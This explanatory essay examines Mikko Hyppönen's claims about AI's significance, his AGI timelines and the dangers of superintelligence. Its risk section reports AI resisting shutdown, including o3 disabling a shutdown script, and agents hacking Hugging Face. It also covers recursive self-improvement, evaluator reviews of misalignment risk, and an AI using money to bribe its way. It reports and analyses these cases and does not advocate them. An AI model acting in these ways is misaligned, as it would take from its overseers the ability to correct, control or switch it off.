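# Mikko Hyppönen on AI as a technological revolution and on machines smarter than people

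## Who is Mikko Hyppönen, and why does he say AI will be bigger than the internet?

Mikko Hyppönen, born in 1969, is a Finnish computer security researcher who has spent most of his career analyzing malicious software, or malware. He sold his first commercial program at 17. In 1991, when he was a database programmer at Data Fellows, his boss handed him a floppy disk with a virus on it. He printed out the code and worked through it with a pencil for several days, he recalled in a November 2023 podcast, Forcepoint's *The Spark of an AI Article in 1983, with Mikko Hypponen*. Data Fellows became F-Secure in 1999 and split in two in 2022, with the business arm taking the name WithSecure. Hyppönen stayed throughout, most of that time as chief research officer.

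Hyppönen already spoke regularly at security conferences. A TED talk in 2011 brought him invitations from other kinds of events, and publishers began asking him for a book. It appeared in Finnish in 2021 as *Internet* and in English in 2022 as *If It's Smart, It's Vulnerable*. SecurityWeek's *Mikko Hypponen Leaves Anti-Malware Industry to Fight Against Drones* reported his 2025 move to Sensofusion, a Finnish company that makes defences against drones. His previous employer sold AI-based defences, and he said in 2023 that it had used machine learning to detect malware for 18 years.

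Readers need four terms to understand Hyppönen's claims about AI. A large language model is an AI system trained on vast amounts of text to produce and analyse language and program code; ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system that can do any intellectual task a human can, and Hyppönen often calls it "human-level intelligence". A superintelligence would be far more capable than any human at intellectual work. Alignment means making an AI system's goals match those of the people it should serve.

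### The claim and its versions

The earliest dated version of the claim comes from Sphere, a conference that WithSecure held in Helsinki in late May 2023. The Cyber Express paraphrased Hyppönen as emphasising that the AI revolution far surpasses the internet revolution in its impact. He was more careful in June at a security summit in Sandton, South Africa, where he told an ITWeb interviewer that AI "might be bigger than the internet revolution". ITWeb published the interview in December as *If it's smart, it's vulnerable* (2023). By 1 January 2024 he had dropped the "might", saying in TNW's *Cybersecurity guru Mikko Hyppönen's 5 most fearsome AI threats for 2024* (2024) that the AI revolution "is going to be bigger than the internet revolution".

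On 6 August 2025, in a keynote at Black Hat, a large security conference in Las Vegas, he called AI "the biggest technological revolution I've seen in my life" (Gonzales, 2025, *Black Hat 2025*). This remark is slightly different from the others because it is a judgement on what he has already seen, not a forecast. He made his boldest claim in an undated interview with the Dutch-language trade magazine Computable, where he went far beyond any comparison with the internet and spoke of a revolution that makes the Industrial Revolution pale.

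These statements don't show his confidence growing over time. The firm paraphrase dates from May 2023, before he hedged in June and again in November. He gives many talks and phrases the point differently from one to the next.

Hyppönen's commercial interest in the claim deserves some weight. Every dated version of it comes from the years when WithSecure paid him, and Sphere was the company's own event. At Sphere in 2024, WithSecure launched a generative AI feature for its security platform, according to ITPro's *WithSecure Sphere 2024 live* (2024), and Hyppönen gave the closing keynote. A firm that sells AI-based defence gains when customers believe AI changes everything. Still, people outside the security trade have reached a similar view. Sasu Tarkoma, a professor of computer science, says in the University of Helsinki's *Artificial intelligence is changing society, the brain and humanity*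 that the present transformation may surpass the arrival of the internet.

### The prediction he took back

Hyppönen had previously ranked the internet first in print. The Finnish edition of his book was titled *Internet*, and according to the blurb on its BookBeat page, the internet revolution was only beginning. In the book, he wrote that history would remember the people now alive as the first to go online. He reasoned that humanity had been offline for a hundred thousand years, went online around the turn of the millennium, and would stay online permanently, so historians centuries from now would mention that before anything else about the period.

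At Sphere in 2023, Hyppönen quoted the passage and said it no longer held. "We will be remembered as the first people who had access to AI", he told the audience, according to The Cyber Express. Six months later, on the Forcepoint podcast, he called the passage one big mistake that he could hardly have avoided, and said he had finished the manuscript about 18 months earlier. He was more cautious about the new prediction this time, saying it was "perfectly possible" that his generation would be known for AI instead and that this seemed more likely every day.

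This correction explains what he means by "bigger" better than the slogans do. He is ranking the two technologies by which marks the sharper break with a very long history. His ranking also changed quickly. The book about the internet's permanent importance needed correcting within two years of its English publication, and a reader might fairly wonder whether the new ranking will last longer than the old one.

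### Why AI arrived when it did

In 1983, when he was 13, Hyppönen read an eight-page article on artificial intelligence in the Finnish magazine *Tekniikan Maailma* ("The World of Technology"). He later tracked down a copy and now regularly discusses it in his talks. As he summarises it, the article predicted that computers would one day be fast enough to learn from data and do human tasks, and that human knowledge would move off paper to make this possible. He considers this a strikingly good forecast. It was right about the mechanism, but its timing, "one day", was too vague to be proved wrong, and he chose the article in hindsight from four decades of writing about AI.

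Hyppönen is interested in why the forecast took forty years to come true. He argues that other revolutions had to finish before AI could take off, an explanation he gave most fully in a September 2023 keynote covered by Nordic Business Forum's *Mikko Hyppönen* (2023). The internet turned news, books and conversation into data that a machine could read. Cloud computing then let companies store it all. Chips also had to become fast enough to process it. He got carried away on this point when he told Forcepoint that putting a man on the moon was easier than making the three-nanometre chips in a current phone. At Sphere in 2024, he held up an Nvidia H100, the processor that AI companies were buying by the thousand, and told the audience that it was the real factor behind the boom.

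The last piece was a method, which Hyppönen credits to "Attention Is All You Need", a 2017 paper by Google researchers that introduced the transformer. Earlier language systems mostly processed text one word at a time. A transformer weighs every word in a passage against the others, and during training it does this for all the words at once. That work is easy to split among many processors, so the method could use the hardware that had become available.

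His favourite example is his own language, Finnish, which has about five million speakers and a reputation for difficulty. The models learned it by being trained on the Finnish books, newspapers and online posts available as data, without anyone teaching them the grammar. He said on the Forcepoint podcast that they speak "probably better Finnish than I do" and that he could not understand how this was possible.

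His account is sound but incomplete, and an episode he leaves out supports it. In 2012 researchers in Toronto used two graphics cards to train a neural network, a type of program whose basic idea dates from the 1950s, on more than a million images that other researchers had collected from the web. Their network beat every rival at recognising objects. Web data and fast chips had revived an old idea five years before the transformer existed.

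If AI could not exist without the internet, however, one could call AI the internet's most important product and count its effects towards the internet's total as well as its own. Hyppönen's claim that AI will be bigger than the internet therefore depends on treating the two as separate revolutions, as he does. That is a reasonable choice, since we don't usually credit the printing press with everything people learned from books.

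### Fast adoption, slow revolutions

In an undated article presenting Hyppönen's view that AI will be bigger than the internet, F-Secure also argues that AI has spread faster. The first web browser came out in 1991, and the internet didn't reach a billion monthly users until January 2009. ChatGPT came out at the end of November 2022 and, according to the article, had more than 1.7 billion monthly users within a year.

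That last number is almost certainly wrong. ChatGPT's maker, OpenAI, reported 100 million weekly users in November 2023, and 1.7 billion matches estimates from the time of monthly visits to the site, which one person can make dozens of times. A weaker form of the argument still holds, because more than a billion people were using AI by late 2026, about four years after ChatGPT's release, while the internet took about eighteen years from the first browser to reach that many.

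Even so, AI was easier to adopt than the internet had been. Early internet users had to buy a computer and a modem, and telephone companies had to lay cables, while ChatGPT's first users opened a web page on a device they already owned. Marco Ciappelli, one of the hosts who interviewed Hyppönen in Melbourne in November 2024 for ITSPmagazine's *The Irreversible Impact of Technology*, made this point, and Hyppönen agreed. AI's fast adoption is therefore partly a result of the internet's earlier success.

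Hyppönen's own theory of revolutions is hard to reconcile with the argument from speed. He said in Melbourne that people overestimate how fast a technological revolution will come and underestimate how large it will be. (He made the same remark at a Sphere conference, but SC Media UK's *Mikko* garbles the quotation and loses the contrast.) His example is the dot-com boom. Investors in 1999 heard that people would shop and watch films online, and all of it came true, but not in 1999 or in the four years that followed. The internet then went further than promised, since almost nobody in 1999 pictured carrying it in a pocket.

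The two positions can be reconciled, because people may take up a tool within months while offices and whole industries need years to reorganise around it. But he does not always keep to the first half of his rule. At Sphere in 2024 he told heise online, in *These are the acute dangers of open source AI systems*, that AI was developing so fast that even people who tried found it hard to keep up, and that the pace was still rising.

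The rule is also weaker evidence than it looks. It is close to a saying that forecasters credit to the American futurist Roy Amara, and people illustrate it with technologies that became enormous, although many others drew similar hype and stayed small. The rule describes how people experience a revolution while it is happening, but they can't use it to determine beforehand whether they are in one.

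Hyppönen said in Melbourne that the world was in the middle of an AI bubble. He pointed out that Intel's and Cisco's shares had never regained their dot-com peaks, and guessed that Nvidia's shares would still be below their 2024 peak 25 years later. They passed it in 2025, so his guess was wrong, though a bubble may still burst. Cisco's shares also passed their dot-com peak in December 2025.

### Companies and jobs

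Hyppönen warned at Nordic Business Forum that companies that adopt AI too late will end up like those that ignored the internet. He mentioned businesses that use AI to write opening emails to possible clients in several languages, and one that uses it to look for anomalies, such as an employee taking an unusual route to the office. He himself used Claude to summarise research papers. He tested it on papers he had written and said the summaries were "perfect". He was a little more guarded in the 2024 heise online interview, where he said that the facts were usually correct but that he checked them, and that company rules kept internal documents and source code out of such systems.

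On the Forcepoint podcast, he also worried about companies rushing to replace people with machines, which he did not expect to work for a while. He thought a worker's job would probably go to "another employee who's better with AI than you are" rather than to AI itself.

He is much blunter in the Computable interview, where he says machines will take over everything that people can handle online. He names lawyers, media workers and translators among those affected, and says plumbers, cooks and carpet layers will keep their jobs. The interview is undated, so it is unclear whether he changed his mind or was thinking of a longer period. The 2023 remark is also less reassuring than it sounds, because if one employee with AI can do the work of two, somebody still loses a job.

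### What "bigger" could mean

AI is not bigger than the internet by number of users. It has a billion or more, while the International Telecommunication Union counted about six billion people online in 2025. Nearly everyone who uses a chatbot reaches it over the internet, so AI can match the internet's number of users but hardly exceed it. If one counts the machine learning inside search engines and social media feeds, as F-Secure does in its article, almost everybody online uses AI already. But that kind of AI was in place years before Hyppönen changed his ranking, so it can't be why he changed it.

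Economic output is a harder test, and AI has not yet passed it. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November 2026 that output per hour in nonfarm businesses rose 2.1 per cent in the year to the third quarter of 2026. That is close to the average annual rise since 1947. Total output would be a poorer guide, because company spending on data centres raises it immediately, whether or not the data centres ever make anyone more productive. Spending on fibre-optic cable had the same effect in 1999.

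The internet was slow to show up in these figures too. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that one could see the computer age everywhere except in the productivity statistics. American productivity grew by roughly 1.5 per cent a year from the early 1970s to 1995, then by nearly 3 per cent a year until about 2004, and then slowed again. Economists attribute much of the faster growth to computers and networks together. ChatGPT is four years old in late 2026, and four years after the first web browser, the internet had not visibly raised productivity.

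So the flat figures don't refute Hyppönen, since they are what his own rule about slow revolutions implies. But they are some evidence against him, because a technology with a billion users should show up in them sooner than the web, which had only tens of millions of users in 1995. To surpass the internet's effect on productivity, AI would have to raise productivity growth by more than the percentage point or so of the late 1990s, or sustain the increase for longer than a decade.

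The remaining measure is place in history, which Hyppönen chose when he corrected his book. No statistic from 2026 can settle that comparison. Much depends on another of his forecasts, that machines will overtake human intelligence within his lifetime. If they do, historians will have little trouble ranking AI above the internet.

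## When does he expect machines to overtake human intelligence, and why?

Hyppönen gave his most precise forecast in October 2019, three years before ChatGPT came out. He said in Computer Weekly's *AI may open dangerous new frontiers in geopolitics* that superhuman intelligence would most likely come from human brain simulators, which are programs that reproduce the workings of a brain on a computer. He allowed that "some other mechanism" might produce it. He said "it's going to take 20 to 30 years to get there", which means between 2039 and 2049.

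His next statement, in an interview published by the investment firm Baillie Gifford in March 2023, looks very different. The writer paraphrased him as saying that the existential threat from such machines probably lay "decades or hundreds of years in the future". That wording dates the threat, not the arrival of AGI. If it were also his date for AGI, Hyppönen would have thought 30 years was enough in 2019, allowed for centuries in March 2023, and dropped that idea before the end of the year. It is more likely that the paraphrase is loose.

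In late May he told the audience at Sphere that AI would surpass human intelligence and that he hoped AGI would come soon, according to The Cyber Express's paraphrase. In June he told the summit in Sandton that humanity would "eventually" be the second most intelligent creation, as Tredger reported in *AI to render humans 'second most intelligent creations'* (2023). He gave no date either time. On a podcast that Forcepoint released on 7 November 2023, he said he expected human-level intelligence "during my lifetime", didn't think it was "too far away", and expected superintelligence "right after that". On 1 January 2024 he repeated the lifetime estimate to TNW and added that he did not think it would happen in 2024.

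Hyppönen's phrase "during my lifetime" doesn't imply an earlier date than his 2019 forecast. He turns 80 in 2049, and a Finnish man of his age can expect to live a little past 80, so the phrase means some time before about 2050, which is where his 2019 range ended. Only his remark that it isn't too far away hints at something sooner, and he gave no date.

The latest statement found in which Hyppönen sets a time limit is from January 2024, and he has been vaguer since. At Sphere in 2024 he told heise online that containing AI systems was important but not a short-term issue, which fits a date some way off. Gonzales reported no date from the Black Hat keynote in August 2025. On 24 March 2026, the security expert Eddy Willems recorded a podcast episode with Hyppönen, *From Viruses to Cyberwar*, at SuperNova's CyberNova conference in Antwerp. When Willems asked whether AI was hype or a real revolution,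 Hyppönen said he was excited to be alive "during the defining years where we might become the second most intelligent being". "Defining years" sounds as if he expects this soon, but "might" is weaker than the "will" he used in 2024, and he was answering in a quick-fire round, where people tend to choose their words less carefully.

### Intelligence without meat

Hyppönen's most basic argument is that machine intelligence is possible. People are intelligent, and their brains are physical objects that obey the same laws as everything else. No law requires intelligence to come from humans or animals, he told Forcepoint, "or let's say from meat", so it could also arise in a machine. He also argues that there is no reason for development to stop at the human level, so superintelligence should follow soon after machines reach it.

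Hyppönen's forecast is about performance, so it could come true even if, as some philosophers believe, a program can't have a mind. John Searle argued in 1980 that a computer can manipulate symbols perfectly without understanding any of them. Even if he was right, a machine could still outperform people at every task.

This argument doesn't establish a date. No law of physics forbids fusion power stations either, but engineers have worked on them since the 1950s without connecting one to the grid.

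Games offer some evidence on whether machines stop at the human level. The chess computer Belle reached master strength in 1983, and Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. In Go, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the European champion in October 2015 and the world's top-ranked player in May 2017. Programs in both games kept improving until no human had a chance against them. Hyppönen is right that the human level was no barrier, but going from strong player to champion took machines fourteen years in chess and nineteen months in Go.

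Unlike chess computers, language models learn mostly from what people have written, so they might slow down near the human level. In mathematics and programming, a computer can check the answers, so a model can also learn by trial and error. Nobody has an automatic check for political judgement or for running a company well. Machines could therefore go far beyond people in some kinds of work and stay near the human level in others for years.

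### The simulated brain

Hyppönen uses brain simulation to explain how machines would get ahead. He told Baillie Gifford it was "quite obvious" that computers would eventually be able to simulate a human brain. Since computers keep getting faster, the simulation would later run 1,000 times faster, then a billion times faster. At that point humans would be the second most intelligent beings on the planet.

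At 1,000 times normal speed, a simulated scientist would complete a forty-year career in about two weeks. At a billion times normal speed, a year of thought would take about three hundredths of a second. But if computing speed doubles every two years, roughly the pace chipmakers kept up for decades, the thousandfold gain takes 20 years and the billionfold gain takes 60. Adding 60 years to the dates he gave in 2019, a brain simulation running at a billion times normal speed would arrive between about 2099 and 2109.

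Speed is also different from quality. In 1993, the American mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed for a thousand years of dog life, would ever arrive at a human insight. A sped-up copy of an average person might read every physics paper in an afternoon and still not think of general relativity. But a thousand fast copies of a good scientist would outproduce any university, at least in fields where they didn't have to wait for experiments.

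The bigger problem is that AI advanced without simulating brains. The European Union's Human Brain Project, which set out in 2013 to simulate a human brain, ended in 2023 without having done so. In 2024 scientists finished a wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 nerve cells, compared with about 86 billion in a human brain. Companies building language models instead trained their systems on text that people had already written. Hyppönen's explanation of the AI boom at Nordic Business Forum in September 2023 did not involve simulated brains.

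Hyppönen told Baillie Gifford that ChatGPT's skill at understanding programs and finding bugs in them came "much faster than I thought". That should have changed his forecast. In 2019 he allowed 20 to 30 years because simulating a brain is "really hard to do", but language models offered a different route, so that difficulty was no longer a reason to expect a wait until 2039. He could have named an earlier year or argued that language models would stall. Instead he said "during my lifetime", which is consistent with either position.

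### An AI that improves itself

Hyppönen has another argument that doesn't depend on brains. In a passage from *If It's Smart, It's Vulnerable* that Tredger quotes, he writes that an AI that can program could examine and improve its own code. The improved version would write a better one, and "quite soon" people would no longer understand the basics of how it worked. He described the steps at Sphere in 2024, according to SC Media UK. The AI compiles its code and runs the new version, tells that version "this is your source code", and instructs it to make an improvement. After a billion repetitions, nobody understands the result. The British mathematician I. J. Good described the same loop in 1965 and called it an "intelligence explosion".

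The procedure suits ordinary software better than it suits language models. The program that runs a language model is fairly short, and the model's abilities lie in billions of numbers, called weights, that training sets. Nobody knows how to make a model much smarter by rewriting those numbers directly, as a programmer rewrites code. To produce a better successor, an AI has to devise a better way of training, and then somebody has to run that training for weeks or months on thousands of expensive chips. If each round took a month, a billion rounds would take 83 million years. Even at one second each, they would take almost 32 years. Hyppönen surely didn't mean the number literally, but his description leaves out the time and hardware that training requires, and both limit how fast an AI could improve itself this way.

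A July 2026 University of Sydney article objects to the idea of a self-improvement loop. It grants that models help improve parts of their own systems, for example by generating training data or writing code, but says that a model "never edits its own weights on the fly" and that humans start every round of training. This describes current practice fairly, but it's a weak reason to dismiss the loop. If an AI designs its successor and a person only approves the training run, most of the improvement still comes from the AI.

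A harder question is how much each round adds to the next. Suppose the first round makes an AI 10 per cent better at AI research, and each later round adds half as much as the one before. The gains are 10, 5, 2.5 and so on, and their total never exceeds 20 per cent. (In general, if the first gain is *g* and each later gain is *r* times the previous one, with *r* between 0 and 1, the total approaches *g*/(1 − *r*).) But if every round makes the AI 10 per cent better than it was before that round, its ability doubles about every seven rounds, and it grows even faster if the rounds also get shorter. Hyppönen gives no reason to think the gains won't shrink, and he needs one because research tends to get harder as the easy discoveries run out.

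Nobody could measure any of this when he wrote the book, but some estimates were available by late 2026. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, examined internal data from the AI company Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published in November. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. In September, Anthropic had published its own estimate that its model Claude, under human supervision, led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from below 1 per cent in February.

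Outsiders can't fully check either figure. Anthropic got the 26 per cent from ratings by its own models, and it redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that the evidence could help other developers go faster. Even if the work that Claude led had taken no time, with the other 74 per cent going on as before, research would have sped up by a factor of about 1.35, not 2. If METR is right about the cause, AI must also be speeding up much of the work that people still lead.

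Even so, this is the best support any of Hyppönen's arguments has received. AI is now making AI research faster, which was only a thought experiment in his book. The figures don't show whether the gains will grow or shrink. If METR found that the pace had doubled again without a matching rise in chips or staff, that would be strong evidence for him. Well-specified tasks are probably also the easiest part of research to speed up, and deciding which questions are worth asking is not a well-specified task.

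His conclusion that nobody will understand the result may not depend on the loop. In March 2023 he was already calling AI systems built by people black boxes that "we don't really fully understand".

### His horizon and other people's

Several heads of AI companies expect AGI much sooner than Hyppönen's phrase requires. Demis Hassabis, who co-founded Google DeepMind, expected it within two to three years, according to The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (October 2026), and said "I'm updating nearer and nearer". He sets a high bar for AGI, requiring the full range of human cognitive abilities. He has proposed testing whether an AI trained only on what people knew in 1911 could derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. He gave a wider range in another 2026 interview, summarised in The AI Corner's *Demis Hassabis Says AGI Arrives in 2 to 5 Years*.

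In November 2026, his co-founder Shane Legg put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50 per cent, with a provisional estimate of 65 per cent. Legg's standard is lower, since he means an AI that can do the kinds of thinking an ordinary person can. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI expected AI to surpass human intelligence by 2030. Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote in January 2025 that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would most likely come in 2026 or 2027. In 2026 he expected AI able to do most or all jobs in "much less than 5 years", according to Lockwood, who collects such forecasts on a personal website.

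All four men work for companies that gain when investors believe AGI is near. Others were far more doubtful, at least in early 2025. Fortune (2025) contrasted Amodei's early date with the view of Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, who doubted that scaling up language models would lead to human-level AI. In a survey that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence published in March 2025, about three quarters of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. Those answers are now more than a year and a half old and predate the speed-up that METR measured.

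If Hassabis is right, Hyppönen will be about 60 when AGI arrives. AGI could take eight times as long as Hassabis's three years and still arrive by 2050. Hyppönen's forecast is therefore much less likely to be wrong than the others, but also much less useful. Anyone can check Legg's forecast at the end of 2027, while Hyppönen's might not be settled for another quarter of a century. A government would also need to prepare very differently for AGI in 2028 than for AGI in 2048.

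It may also be hard to tell when the forecast has come true. "Second most intelligent" assumes that all minds can be ranked on one scale and that machines will at some point pass people on it. The University of Sydney article objects to the word "surpass" and calls this scale "a ladder that doesn't exist". Machines beat people at chess in 1997 and at Go twenty years later, and they may go on overtaking people one ability at a time, without any year in which humanity clearly becomes second. Hassabis avoids this problem by requiring the full range of human abilities, so the date depends on when machines gain the last one. Hyppönen's "human-level intelligence" could work the same way, but he names no test for it.

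## What dangers does he see in machines smarter than people, and what would he do about them?

Hyppönen told Baillie Gifford in March 2023 that the result of machines becoming smarter than people is "probably going to be very good or very bad". He has described the dangers of people losing control of such a machine, rivals fighting over it before it exists, terrorists or criminals getting hold of it, and the machine having its own money. He has said much less about remedies.

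### Losing control

In a passage of *If It's Smart, It's Vulnerable* that Tredger quotes, Hyppönen writes that it might seem "a fundamental evolutionary mistake" for people to build a supreme intelligence in their own biosphere. He adds that once people are only the second most intelligent, their whole existence could be at risk. Other animals are already in that position. Gorillas are stronger than people, but their survival depends on human decisions about forests and hunting.

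But a superior intelligence is dangerous only if it pursues something that harms people. Animals compete because natural selection favoured the ones that did, and nobody has bred language models that way. The University of Sydney article points out that current systems have no goals of their own. People supply the goal, and a program has to feed it back to the model at every step for anything to happen.

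But a goal that comes from outside can still lead to harm. Benton (2026) reports in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* that hundreds of OpenAI's agents recently hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for developers. The American computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that a system pursuing almost any goal will do better if it keeps running and gathers resources. If he is right, a machine could resist a shutdown without having a survival instinct.

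Hyppönen writes in his book that it is "almost too easy to fool ourselves" into thinking we could simply switch the machine off, because a supreme AI could anticipate every human move and ensure its survival in ways nobody could imagine. Computer worms offer some support for this, since Conficker appeared in 2008 and was still on hundreds of thousands of machines a decade later. But a worm is tiny and runs on an ordinary PC, while a leading AI model needs racks of expensive chips, and for now its owners can find those racks and cut the power. Richard Socher, who runs the AI company Recursive, said at the Slush conference in Helsinki in November 2026 that the company had no kill switch, according to Cedar News' *Mitä jos supertekoäly riistäytyy käsistä?* (2026), a short summary of a Finnish newspaper report.

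Hyppönen also assumes that the machine would try to stay on. "The Off-Switch Game", a 2016 paper by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues at Berkeley, examined that assumption. In the paper, a robot can take an action but doesn't know *U*, the action's value to a person. It can act at once, switch itself off (worth 0), or wait and let the person decide. A person who knows *U* will allow the action if *U* is positive and press the switch if it is negative. Waiting is therefore worth E[max(*U*, 0)] on average, which is never less than max(E[*U*], 0), the value of the better of the other two options. Suppose the action has a 60 per cent chance of being worth 10 and a 40 per cent chance of being worth −10. Acting at once is worth 2 on average, and waiting is worth 6.

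The robot therefore has a reason to leave the switch alone if it aims at what the person wants, is unsure what that is, and expects the person to judge correctly. So a superintelligence wouldn't necessarily resist being switched off, although Hyppönen's passage implies that it would. But nobody knows how to guarantee those conditions in a language model. Palisade Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, found in 2025 that OpenAI's o3 model sometimes disabled a script meant to shut it down, even when explicitly told to allow the shutdown.

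### Children and other creations

Hyppönen likes to make this point by comparing AI to children. One of the slides for his 2023 keynote at TROOPERS, a security conference in Germany, reads "We can't control our creations, just like we can't control our kids". He made the same remark half-jokingly to Forcepoint that year.

The comparison probably understates the problem. Children are born with human dispositions, such as attachment to the people around them, and no child ends up thousands of times more capable than its parents. When children go wrong, other adults of roughly equal ability can stop them. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligence would probably kill everyone. In a passage quoted by The Spectator, they warn that "you don't get what you train for" and describe a mind "absolutely different from anything that humans evolved."

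Parents do shape their children without controlling them, and developers attempt something similar with alignment. Developers have some advantages over parents, since they choose what a model learns from, can test thousands of copies, and can return to an earlier version. But twin studies generally find that genes explain close to half of the differences in adult personality, and that the family home explains little. If so, developers have no way to pass on much of what makes children turn out like their parents.

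The best recent evidence on how well this is going comes from Anthropic and its outside reviewers. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers the danger of its models acting against people's intentions in high-stakes settings. The company had raised its rating of that risk from "very low" to "low" (ai.rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026). In October, three METR researchers examined this rating in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Their best guess was that "low" was right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were still limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

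That offers little reassurance, because Hyppönen is worried about machines more capable than people. If the risk is low mainly because the models can't do enough, the finding will stop being true as they improve. Anthropic itself acknowledges, as a limitation of its analysis, that relevant capabilities "might change suddenly with scale".

The October review was also light, since Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. That month, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team was getting access similar to an employee's. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which drew on extensive private data, again judged the catastrophic risk from the company's July models to be low, this time the risk from AI that automates research. It added that the models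 had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

### A crisis before the machine exists

In 2019 Hyppönen told Computer Weekly that announcing a superhuman AI would "increase the likelihood of conflict". This danger exists even if the machine never misbehaves, or doesn't work at all. In his scenario, a government or a company announces that it will unveil such an AI within a month. Its rivals "immediately see the endgame", because whoever has the machine will win every competition, out-invent everyone and win every war. They conclude that they must steal the technology at any cost, or destroy it if they can't.

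Suppose a rival believes the announcement with probability *q*, expects sabotage to succeed with probability *p*, and would lose *L* if the machine arrived. It attacks when *q* × *p* × *L* is greater than what it expects to lose by attacking. If the machine would cause it to lose everything, the rival has reason to attack even if it doubts the announcement and the raid is risky. If being first brings only a temporary lead, as it did with the atomic bomb, *L* is much smaller and a war is hard to justify.

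States have done both things he describes. Soviet spies stole the design of the American atomic bomb in the 1940s. Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981, and the Stuxnet worm, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, wrecked Iranian centrifuges around 2010. None of these started a war between the countries involved, but Israel's attack on Iran's nuclear programme in June 2025 led to twelve days of fighting.

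The announcement is the least believable part of the story. A government that expected its rivals to react this way would keep quiet until the machine was running. Company leaders, however, have been naming dates for AGI for years without anyone bombing a data centre. Perhaps rivals don't believe them yet, or progress may be so gradual that no single month looks like the last chance to act.

Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, start from the same threat in "Superintelligence Strategy" (March 2025) but reach a more hopeful conclusion. They argue that any state racing for AI dominance should expect its rivals to sabotage the project, first with covert cyberattacks and, if those fail, with physical attacks on data centres. Since every state knows this beforehand, none has much reason to try. They call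 this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. These states would know years ahead what to expect from one another, whereas the rivals in Hyppönen's scenario have a month to react to a surprise.

Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney objected in "Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work" (2025) that the nuclear comparison fails because a missile launch is unmistakable, while a state can't easily tell how close a rival is to superintelligence or whether sabotage has stopped it. A government may therefore strike too early or not at all.

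Hyppönen's remarks about cyberweapons in general suggest another objection. He said in Sandton in 2023 that nuclear powers show off their missiles in parades, but "with cyber weapons, there are no deterrents". He had explained to Baillie Gifford that nobody knows who has which cyberweapons, that their owners can't parade them, and that each one may work for only 12 to 36 months before a software update makes it useless. A secret weapon like that can wreck a rival's project, but it can't deter the rival from starting one. A threat to bomb data centres can, but it is much closer to the conflict that everyone wants to avoid. On this point his pessimism seems better founded than the deterrence theory.

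### The wrong owner

At the Sandton summit Hyppönen also warned about AGI in the hands of terrorist organisations, "power-hungry moguls" and cybercriminal masterminds, in Tredger's paraphrase. He also described a race for AGI, almost certainly one between organisations. Tredger reports it as a race between humans and bots, but Hyppönen's slides from the same year mention OpenAI's promise to help any other organisation that gets close to AGI first.

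Terrorists and criminals are unlikely to win that race because they have far less money than AI developers. Hyppönen told Forcepoint that the biggest ransomware gangs would be "unicorns", start-ups worth at least a billion dollars, if they were legal companies. By comparison, a critic's list of complaints about Anthropic, reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), includes deals for $500 billion worth of computing power.

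A gang could steal a model instead of building one, since a trained model is a set of files. TNW's writer, not Hyppönen, suggested that his law about smart devices might apply to superintelligent machines. If it does, thieves may be able to break in. They would still need enough chips to run the model, and the original owner would still have it, along with far more hardware. Moguls and governments are a more serious worry. Some moguls already own AI companies and don't need to steal anything. Tredger's list omits governments, but in Hyppönen's 2019 scenario a government could be the first to build the machine.

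The danger of a bad owner is also hard to reconcile with his fear of losing control. If nobody can control a superintelligence, it hardly matters who owns it, since a terrorist couldn't control it either. Ownership matters only if the owner can control the system, and then better control gives a bad owner more power. Both fears could be justified if people can direct the first AGI but not its successors. But Hyppönen expects superintelligence to follow AGI almost immediately, which would leave a bad owner little time to use the AGI.

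### An AI with a billion dollars

Hyppönen told Forcepoint that the idea of a self-aware superhuman intelligence was scary, and scarier if it had "a billion dollars in its bank account". He said it could bribe its way wherever it wanted to go, and would probably be very good at making money by trading shares or cryptocurrencies or setting up companies. He concluded that people must not give AI certain rights, "things like right for ownership", and admitted that this sounded like a science fiction plot.

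The idea was less far-fetched than he made it sound. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider a legal status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated robots, mainly to settle who pays for the damage they cause. The Commission never proposed one, but an AI might not need it. In a 2014 article on "independently wealthy software", the American law professor Shawn Bayern described a workaround. A person sets up a limited liability company whose operating agreement binds it to follow a program's decisions, and then leaves, so that the company has no human members. Other lawyers dispute that courts would accept this. A cryptocurrency wallet is simpler, because anyone or anything with the password can spend what is in it.

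Refusing AI the right to own property would therefore not stop a determined superintelligence from getting money. It would still help, because banks and company registries would have to look for a human owner, and an AI would need human accomplices, who can be caught or change their minds.

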